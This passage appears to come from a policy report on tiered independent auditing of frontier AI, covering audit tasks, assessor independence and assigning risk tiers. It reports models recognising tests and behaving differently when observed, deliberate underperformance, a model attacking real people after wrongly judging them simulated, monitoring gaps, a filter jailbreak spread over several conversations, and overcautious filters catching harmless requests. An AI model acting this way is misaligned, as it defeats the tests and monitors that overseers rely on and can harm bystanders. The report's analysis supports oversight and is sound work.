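| Reproducing the developer's evaluations | None | A quarter, chosen at random by the auditors | Half, plus any on which the release decision depends |
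| Safeguard red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) | A few days | Several weeks, with specialists in the main risk | The same, repeated whenever the safeguards change |
| Log sampling | None | 300 random logs | 3,000 random logs |
| Staff interviews | Key staff | Safety, security, policy and product staff | Anyone the auditors ask to see |
| Continuous monitoring | None | Regular checks that customers are using the audited model | Automatic alerts about changes to models, deployments and computing use |
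| Nearest AAL | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-2 now, with parts of AAL-3 |

The sample sizes are based on how rare a fault the auditors could expect to find. If a fraction *p* of all logs contains a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* logs includes at least one example is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sample of 300 logs has about a 95% chance of including a fault present in 1% of logs, and a sample of 3,000 has about the same chance for a fault present in 0.1%. These figures hold for detection only if the company hands over complete logs and the auditors recognise the fault.

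The table's requirement for the high tier is the most that auditors can plausibly do now. Until AAL-3 is practical, the most dangerous models will get less reliable audits than they need. A regulator could compensate by limiting who may use such a model until auditors can support a stronger conclusion.

Birch, the imaginary developer whose $100 million in revenue is too low for Illinois to require an audit, is an example of how the table would work. Suppose that with its safeguards off, Birch's model can significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It can't help design new weapons or carry out a major cyberattack alone, and Birch doesn't use it for sensitive work. The table would put this model in the middle tier.

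The auditors begin with their own capability tests, partly to confirm the tier. Birch has run 40 evaluations, so they repeat ten. Suppose four of the 40 results are misleading. The auditors then have a 70% chance of picking at least one, compared with 95% if they repeated 20, the minimum at the high tier. They find one, where the score was too low because Birch cut the model off before it had finished reasoning about a laboratory problem. The auditors widen the sample and find the other three.

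Meanwhile, two biologists spend three weeks attacking the filter and get a dangerous answer by spreading their question over several conversations. Birch improves the filter, and the biologists try again without success. In the random sample of 300 logs, the auditors find four cases in which staff recorded a safety test as passed although the model had failed it, which suggests an error rate of about 1.3%. The auditors also learn in interviews that the manager who approved the release never looked at the logs.

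The auditors can now report that the biologists defeated the original filter but not the improved one, that Birch had understated some of the model's capabilities, and that the company had not properly followed its release procedure. They can't rule out a second model that Birch never mentioned. The compliance audit that Illinois requires of larger companies might have found the problem with the release procedure, but the law wouldn't have required auditors to attack the filter.

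### Cost, scarce auditors and box-ticking

Birch's audit would cost about $1 million, or 1% of its annual revenue. For a company with $10 million in revenue, the same audit would take 10%, which is a serious burden. But tiers can reduce the total cost of auditing. If three of ten models belong in the middle tier and seven in the low tier, auditing all ten would cost about $6.2 million, using the midpoint of the AAL-1 estimate. Giving all ten an AAL-2 audit would cost at least $10 million. A public or industry fund could help a small developer pay for the audit of a middle-tier model, but cutting the audit because the company is small would not make the model less dangerous.

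Penalties also have to rise with the cost of audits. Illinois caps the penalty for a first failure to arrange an audit at $1 million. If the state required AAL-2 without raising that cap, skipping the audit could be as cheap as paying for it.

Automation may make audits cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings. The developer's staff also have to spend time on the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a company liaison to reduce that burden.

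The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind their capabilities. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood team had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Brundage's institute does not intend to fill the gap itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank, though it plans to do some pilot audits.

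Still, staffing may be manageable if only some models need deep audits. If a middle-tier audit took six people six months, ten audits a year would need the equivalent of 30 full-time staff. Specialised nonprofits and government institutes had a few hundred staff at the end of 2025, though many of them do other work. The supply of specialists, such as the biologists who attacked Birch's filter, may be the tighter limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, and letting people without full accreditation do technical work under a lead auditor. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools, which would help most at the low tier, where the tasks vary least.

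When qualified auditors are scarce, a rule should allow low-tier audits to be postponed but still require high-tier ones, even if that delays a release. It shouldn't lower the minimum tasks. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one.

The most direct objection to fixed tasks is that they encourage box-ticking. Developers who know that auditors will sample 300 logs may tidy the logs instead of fixing the problem. A fixed list of tasks can also go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Wide access also doesn't guarantee a useful result, a concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*.

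Minimum tasks should therefore leave auditors free to choose their methods and to do more than the minimum. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to design their own tests, widen an audit when they find something unexpected, and keep their test questions out of the developer's training data. They also suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the two auditors often disagreed, the regulator would know that the tasks were too vague or that the auditors weren't good enough.

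Auditors also need to be able to publish unwelcome findings. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, citing Reuters, reported in October that both companies had tried to control what independent auditors published. OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Some redaction is reasonable, but a company could complete every task in the table and still withhold the most important result from the public.

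Dropping the list would not prevent box-ticking, because companies could then choose easier checks. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* described AI safety claims as still based entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they had selected. A minimum list would at least stop a developer from seeking out an assessor willing to skip the filter test. The regulator should revise the list regularly, removing tasks that rarely find anything and adding ones that would have caught flaws discovered later.

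## How independent the assessor must be at each level

A developer can accept every minimum task and still influence the results by choosing the assessor and what the assessor sees. Safety standards therefore also set independence requirements for assessors, usually stricter ones at higher integrity levels.

### Three kinds of independence

The 2004 edition of IEEE's standard divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem, because people close to a design tend to overlook its subtler errors. The checkers also use their own test tools, or first test any specialised tools they share with the developer, since a faulty tool could hide a fault in the software.

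The imaginary developer Birch got a misleading score because its test program cut the model off too early. Its auditors would have got the same score if they had used that program. Similarly, an evaluator who uses a developer's own AI model to search that developer's logs should first check that the model reports what it finds.

Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking and decides which parts of the software to examine, how and when. It reports to the project's managers and the developers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control the checking budget and can't divert it when the project runs late.

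### Five forms of checking

IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each on the three kinds of independence.

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

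In the classical form, a separate organisation does the checking but works closely enough with the developers that its findings reach them quickly. Level 4 software generally requires this form. The annex describing the five forms is only informative, so the requirement comes from the regulations and standards that apply to a project.

The modified form suits level 3. Suppose a hospital group orders the insulin pump from a main contractor, which writes the dosing software and hires another firm to check it. The checking firm has its own staff and a protected budget, but it reports to the contractor, which could steer it away from a weak module. The benefit for the hospital group is that it has only one contract to manage.

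Integrated checkers are outsiders who work beside the developers and review unfinished work. They can catch mistakes early, but they may start to share the developers' assumptions. Internal checkers are the developer's own employees, preferably ones who didn't write the software. They know the system well, but they feel pressure from colleagues and depend on the development group for funding. Embedded checkers are also employees. They mainly confirm that the developers follow procedures, and they aren't specifically assigned to run independent tests.

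AI companies use "embedded evaluator" to mean almost the opposite of what IEEE means by "embedded". METR's team at Anthropic works inside the company but belongs to another organisation, so it is closest to IEEE's integrated form. A regulator that copied the word "embedded" from IEEE would be asking for the weakest form of checking.

### Independence in other standards

IEC 61508 sets the minimum independence of the assessor who judges whether a system is safe enough.

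| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A separate person |
| SIL 2 | A separate person or department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option is more appropriate if the design is complex, the technology is new or the developer has little experience with similar systems. All three conditions are common in frontier AI.

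ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has levels from A to D, with D the most demanding. It defines four degrees of independence for its reviews. The last column below gives the level at which each degree applies to the overall safety assessment.

| Degree | Who does the review | Level |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, if the recommended review takes place | B |
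| I1 | Someone other than the author | Used only for other reviews |
| I2 | Someone outside the team who reports to a different direct manager | C |
| I3 | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority over release | D |

ISO 26262 doesn't require this assessment at level A, but it requires I3 independence for the review of the hazard analysis at every level, because that analysis determines the level. The AI equivalent would be for outsiders to confirm every model's tier, even if the developer's own staff did much of the later testing on low-tier models.

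DO-178C, the aviation standard, specifies which objectives the developer must meet with independence.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

For verification, independence means only that the work is checked by someone other than its author or by a suitable tool. At levels C and D, the objectives that require independence all concern quality assurance, whose staff must have the authority to get problems corrected.

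Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives, but level A requires independence for 12 more of them than level B does. Comparing only the number of tasks therefore understates how much the boundary between the top two levels matters. The same is true of IEEE's levels 3 and 4, which generally require different forms of independence.

NASA's software rules require independent verification and validation for all projects in its top category, and for those in the second category whose payloads have one of the two strictest risk classifications. A project's category depends on factors such as cost and whether the mission carries a crew. The agency's safety chief can also require it for other projects. A similar power would be useful for AI because a model that costs little to develop can still be dangerous.

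These standards contain no data on how many more faults a separate organisation finds than a separate department does. Their independence requirements, like their minimum tasks, are based on judgment.

### AI evaluators on the same scale

The ratings below apply IEEE's definitions to the main AI arrangements. They are rough, since contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
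|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal reviewers | Conditional | Conditional or minimal | Conditional or minimal |
| Evaluator the developer hires and pays | Rigorous if it designs its own tests | Conditional | Conditional |
| Nonprofit that takes no money from developers | Rigorous, or conditional if it works inside the company | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Rival developer in a reciprocal test | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
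| Government institute | Rigorous | Conditional without a legal right of access | Rigorous |

Companies still do most of the assessment themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, their own teams typically assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, while third parties confirm or supplement the results. Brundage and colleagues don't count internal audit departments as independent, even those separate from the product teams.

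An evaluator hired by the developer can design better tests than the developer's staff and still worry about losing its next contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter would rule out evaluators that frontier companies own or govern, that accept payment contingent on their findings, or that have other significant business with the companies. A consulting firm that helps clients adopt AI could struggle to meet the last condition. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

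The developer usually also chooses the evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the four organisations OpenAI selected for its pilot, but a company that has chosen well can still pick more lenient evaluators the following year.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried reciprocal testing in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Rivals have the necessary expertise and don't depend on each other for money. But a company may want to embarrass a competitor, or may go easy on it in the hope of similar treatment. Companies that train models in similar ways may also share blind spots.

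A government institute comes closest to the classical form of independence because it has its own staff, methods and budget. It can still face political pressure, such as from ministers who want their country's AI companies to succeed. It needs the developer's cooperation unless the law gives it access, as EU law does for the Commission.

Almost every outside evaluator has limited managerial independence, because an evaluator that can examine only what the developer offers doesn't fully control the scope of its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

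### AEF-1 and the AI Assurance Levels

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop it, describes how it applies AEF-1 in its own work:

- It chooses its methods and controls the analysis in its public reports.
- It discloses any funding from developers, which for some assessments covers its costs, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
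- Developers can identify confidential information for redaction but can't remove unfavourable findings.
- It states which model versions it could use and whether redactions affect its conclusions.

It also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions entirely private, so that a developer can't prepare a model for them.

These practices protect technical independence well. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's treatment of money and careers is weaker, because the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

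Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company and gives his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the new evaluation organisation through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Nobody has made payment conditional on the findings, but the evaluator has strong reasons to judge the company favourably.

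In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's 12 member organisations for sharing funders and exchanging staff with industry. The head of one member, for example, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties show a potential conflict of interest but don't prove that any finding was biased. METR, another member, kept its access to Anthropic after criticising the company's risk report, but that is one case, and a less prominent evaluator might not have felt able to be so critical.

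AEF-1 is a minimum, whereas Brundage and colleagues tighten the independence terms at each AI Assurance Level.

| Level | Who audits | Independence terms |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2 | One or more accredited organisations | Cooling-off periods between jobs, income from a range of clients, disclosed terms of engagement |
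| AAL-3 | Several accredited auditors | Stricter financial disclosure, payment from a source other than the company, an oversight body that can inspect the audit |
| AAL-4 | Accredited lead auditors with specialist subcontractors | Probably government involvement, and possibly security clearances and representatives of several countries |

The company being audited can pay for the audit up to AAL-2, the level proposed for the leading developers in the near term. By contrast, IEEE's modified form of independence, which suits level 3 software, already has a separate budget. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026.

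### Scarce experts and insiders' knowledge

Stricter independence rules shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it or have recently worked for them. Charnock and colleagues consider excluding all of these experts impractical and undesirable, and prefer that conflicts of interest be disclosed and managed in proportion to their seriousness.

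Financial auditors' usual limits on income from one client would also be hard to apply. Brundage and colleagues report typical benchmarks of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all clients pay the same amount, an auditor needs ten to meet the 10% benchmark and seven to meet the 15% one. If it worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The auditor could add clients outside frontier AI, but a small specialist might then have less time for the most dangerous models.

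The other argument for relaxing the rules is that insiders know the company's systems, but a finding from METR's three weeks at Anthropic supports deep access for outsiders much more than it supports relying on the company's own reviewers. METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting could mislabel the activity of internal AI agents, so that much of it could escape monitoring. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems, yet the evaluator who found it was an outsider whom Anthropic had let in.

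Long access creates a risk that evaluators can become friendly with the people they assess. Rotating evaluators helps, but each replacement has to learn the company's systems. Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers from outside the company periodically review the findings. They also recommend considering cooling-off periods. Some senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

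Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company being audited and require other participants to disclose theirs. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor without leading the audit. The lead auditor could become a front for that subcontractor, so Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

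The shortage of experts is a much weaker reason to compromise on who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to a common assessment fund, so the same experts could do the same work without billing the company they assess. The plan would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but the Forum represents the developers, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators and set their budgets.

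Independence should rise with the tier, but the three kinds need not rise together. A regulator could require pooled funding and the evaluator's control over its report at every tier, since neither uses up scarce experts. It could reserve strict cooling-off periods, rotation and a second audit team for the highest tier. Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest achieves little if the company can ignore the report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must carry weight in the company's decisions.

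## Assigning a tier before the capabilities are known

Engineers can assign the insulin pump's dosing function to level 4 before anyone has written its code, because they know at the concept stage what the function will do and that an overdose can kill. The repeated reviews under IEEE 1012 start from that knowledge. An AI developer, however, begins training without knowing whether the model will be able to help someone make a weapon. Testers find out afterwards, and users may discover further abilities by writing better prompts, connecting new tools or using more inference compute.

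Someone has to choose a provisional tier on incomplete evidence because assessors can't wait for the capability results. They need time to recruit specialists and negotiate access, and the deepest assessments include watching the company's decisions during training.

### Forecasting from compute and smaller models

A developer can train several small models, measure how a test score rises with compute, and extend the curve to the large model it plans to build. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) checked this method by predicting a model's result only from models trained with less compute. On the benchmark tested, the forecasts were useful if some of those models had at least a hundredth of the target's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would therefore want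 trial runs of about 10^24.

Many skills don't follow a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that simple scaling trends closely fitted task performance in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could reverse or remove the trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own analysis that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

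Pretraining loss is a somewhat better guide than compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have named those abilities beforehand. A developer could use loss to recognise that a new model has caught up with one that assessors have already examined, but not to learn what abilities a more advanced model would have. Post-training also weakens the link between loss and abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can perform very differently after post-training, and so estimates the upper limit of what a given amount of compute can achieve. That limit is more useful than an average for assigning a tier, since the assessor wants to know how capable the model could turn out to be.

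Outsiders usually lack the data for any of these forecasts. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record on 62 AI systems. That record had no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete half the time.

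Release dates are public and predict test scores fairly well. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods by fitting each to earlier models and testing it on later ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on users' preferences between pairs of answers or a single score summarising several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

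| Starting point | Direct forecast | Through user ratings | Through the summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and user ratings to forecast scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They expected the best agents to reach 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval for reaching 90% of April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in February, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran. The model passed 90% about ten months ahead of the central forecast and two months before the interval began.

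The comparison is inexact, because Anthropic used only part of the benchmark, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for recent gains from inference compute. But the forecast was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, because a regulator who relied on it to schedule assessors would have booked them about ten months too late.

AI models have not solved the problem either. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could predict the progress of individual runs. Across the data sources, none did better than assuming the latest score would stay the same. When progress had stalled, the models predicted gains that did not occur. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run, in addition to the run's score so far, increased the error by 27%.

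Forecasts are good enough for deciding when to start looking for assessors, but their record gives little reason to exempt a model from assessment because of a forecast.

### Testing during training

A developer can also test the model during training. The EU's Code of Practice requires lighter evaluations at trigger points. Samwald and colleagues list several ways to define these points, including elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute and the tools a model can use. A developer might run automated tests whenever training compute doubles, and again before the model gets internet access and before customers can buy ten times as much reasoning per question.

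Some abilities may have warning signs before they appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied how small language models learn to continue a pattern they have seen earlier in a text. In all three model families examined, an internal component that attends to the preceding token developed before this ability did. An alarm based on that component also went off earlier than one based on the model's loss in four of five sets of training runs.

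The researchers had registered a prediction about that comparison in advance, and it was wrong about both measures. The component gave more warning than they expected, and loss also worked better. Copying a pattern is also far simpler than designing a pathogen. Developers would need to know which internal change to watch for before a dangerous ability appears, and they could still miss an ability that develops in another way.

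Some of the most important tests are too slow to repeat at every trigger point. To judge whether a model can replace rare weapons specialists, developers compare it with expert researchers or measure how much it helps them. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on such labour-intensive evaluations. Developers can use quick automated tests to decide when to begin the slow ones, provided the quick tests still distinguish between models. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research could no longer do this because models had reached the top of the scale, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

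### Timeline estimates and safety margins

The Code requires a provider to estimate when it will reach a new risk tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider has to explain its assumptions. The AI Office receives the estimate with the rest of the framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation, but the public may see much less.

If a provider estimated a 30% chance of reaching a new biological tier within six months, the AI Office could start looking for biologists at once. It could also compare providers' estimates with what happens. Events rated at 30% should happen about three times in ten, and a provider whose models repeatedly reached tiers earlier than estimated would have to justify its next estimate much more carefully.

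The Code's safety margin allows for errors in the assessment. When providers set it, they must consider that a model may improve after the tests, that the tests may not have drawn out its full abilities, that similar assessments may have been wrong before, and that somebody may get around the safeguards. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so providers must work out its size themselves.

A provider can start by using past forecast errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins at 60% on some test and forecasts are typically wrong by about 10 points. The provider could treat any model with a forecast of 50% or more as having reached the tier. But Opus 4.6 beat the January forecast for Cybench by 34 points only a month later. A margin based on the typical error would have been far too small in that case, so a provider should consider its largest errors as well as its average error.

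### Why a low score can mislead

Testing the finished model removes the need for a forecast, but a low score may still reflect a weak test. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about 33% on a software benchmark when Pimpale and colleagues ran it with a simple scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and manages its steps). The same model scored 62% with the best public scaffold. If a tier began at 50%, the model's tier would depend on which scaffold was used.

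Models can also recognise tests. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the idea. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which looks inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 showed strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better. Without that estimate, an assessor can't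 correct the result and can only trust it less.

Assessors also cannot rely on the model to say when it suspects it is being tested. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model spoke less about being tested than its predecessor did, yet could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the British findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

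A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less for measuring its ability, provided it still tries its best. Models can deliberately underperform when told to, but CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) noted in January that UK AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Alignment tests are more vulnerable because a model can pass them by behaving well only while it believes it is being observed.

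A model can also wrongly believe that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. A bad test result should therefore count for more than a good one when assigning a tier.

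### Choosing the higher tier without proof

Developers have sometimes applied a higher tier's safeguards because they could not rule that tier out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections, without having established that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards that year after tests could not rule out that their models would give meaningful help with biological weapons.

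This continued in 2026. In June, gentic.news reported that Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5 to be above its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but below the one for new weapons, and had introduced protections for both. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the judgment about new weapons "with some uncertainty", and the company kept the biological safeguards from the previous release. OpenAI likewise tightened security around Astra in August, and within weeks it confirmed that the model was Critical.

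A model can also inherit a provisional tier from one that assessors already know. According to the blog post *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as passing every threshold it had treated earlier models as passing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 justifies much of its risk assessment by comparison with Fable 5, which was more capable overall. Inheriting a tier saves a lot of work, but it depends on the older assessment being right and the new model having no unusual strength that an overall comparison would hide.

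Precaution can get in the way of legitimate use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist doing legitimate research would probably meet them far more often.

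Assigning safeguards doesn't guarantee that they work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards that lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with them, until April 2026. For those eleven months, a precautionary tier was in place, but its filters weren't running in the affected chats. An outside assessor who sampled traffic from every group of users might have found the gap much sooner.

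These companies used precaution to choose safeguards, but rarely to decide how much outsiders should check. A regulator could extend this precaution to external assessment by giving a model whose tier is in doubt the higher tier's assessment, then moving it down if the assessors rule out the dangerous capability. gentic.news argues that a threshold that counts as crossed only when a company has proof will be biased towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels. Once a model reached a warning level, the developer would have to show that it was still below the main threshold.

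### When a deep assessment is worth the money

Giving a deep assessment to every model whose tier is in doubt would soon exhaust the supply of assessors. A quick screening test can reduce the number of candidates for deep assessment, but a regulator still has to decide what to do with the models that pass it.

Suppose experience suggests that 20% of new models belong in the upper tier. Suppose also that the screen catches 80% of those and clears 90% of the rest. Among 100 models, the results would be as follows.

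| | Belongs in the upper tier | Belongs in the lower tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen raises an alarm | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Screen clears the model | 4 | 72 | 76 |

The screen clears 76 models, four of which are dangerous enough for the upper tier, so a cleared model has a 5.3% chance of belonging there. If a deep assessment costs $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit, assessing all 76 would cost $76 million and find the four that the screen missed, or $19 million per missed model. Assessing them all is therefore worth the money if it would avert the loss from a miss and that loss averages more than about $19 million.

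Not every miss leads to disaster, so the relevant figure is the average loss per miss. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes $1 billion in damage. If one miss in 50 caused that much damage, the average loss would be $20 million, just enough to justify assessing a model that had passed the screen.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows by changing one at a time.

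| Change to the example | Chance that a cleared model belongs in the upper tier | Average loss at which a deep assessment pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | $19 million |
| Screen catches only 50% of upper-tier models | 12.2% | $8.2 million |
| 5% of models belong in the upper tier | 1.2% | $86.5 million |
| 50% of models belong in the upper tier | 18.2% | $5.5 million |
| Deep assessment averts only half the loss | 5.3% | $38 million |

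The screen would catch fewer upper-tier models if elicitation were weak or if a model held back during tests. In either case, a deep assessment would be worthwhile at a much lower loss. Delay would raise the loss needed to justify one. If waiting cost the developer another $5 million, the average loss would have to exceed $114 million.

Running a second screen seems like an easy alternative, but it should use different methods from the first and preferably come from different people. Two tests that use the same poor scaffold, or that a model recognises equally easily, will probably miss the same models. If the two screens' errors were unrelated, the second would catch most of the remaining four models and reduce the chance for a model cleared twice to about 1.2%.

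Nobody has measured the 20% or the 80% for real models. A regulator could estimate what share of upper-tier models a screen catches by trying it on models that deeper assessments have already placed in that tier. It could also give a random sample of cleared models a deep assessment to estimate what share were cleared wrongly.

### Reopening a tier

A correct tier can become wrong after the assessment ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers change their systems so often that parts of an audit's conclusion may mislead readers within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

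The Code similarly requires a provider's Model Report to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months. Providers must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in a model's abilities casts doubt on the frameworks.

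For example, a certificate for Birch's model could apply to one version with a specified set of tools, a maximum amount of reasoning per question and the improved biological filter. The table is an original illustration of what might be grounds for reconsidering the model's tier.

| Event | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Birch trains the model further | Capability and alignment tests |
| Birch adds a tool or allows much more reasoning | The capability tests that the change could affect |
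| Researchers publish a better elicitation method | The tests that the method could affect |
| Somebody defeats the filter | Tests of the safeguards |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | Any test that should have predicted it |
| A set period passes | A quick screen, and the full assessment if the result has changed |

If every small update voided the certificate, a company that updates its software daily would never hold a valid one. The certificate therefore has to define in advance what counts as a material change. Brundage and colleagues would time assessments according to how fast each part changes, with automated monitoring of a model's behaviour, reviews after major releases and incidents, and periodic deep assessments of things that change more slowly, such as safety culture.

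*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows why the rating should be open to revision even when a model stays the same. In February, the company had rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as very low. In August it raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests came to light. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened after the company disclosed the gap in its filters. Both are ratings of risk rather than capability tiers, but in each case new evidence changed an earlier judgment.

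A model's tier can also change because the definition of a threshold changes. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the company for narrowing its threshold for new biological weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help. A model could fall below the narrower threshold even though it would have crossed the earlier one. A certificate should therefore name the version of the threshold that the assessors used, and a new version should prompt them to review the tier.

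### A 14-day wait

A developer may start using a new model internally as soon as training ends, before anyone outside the company has assessed it. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

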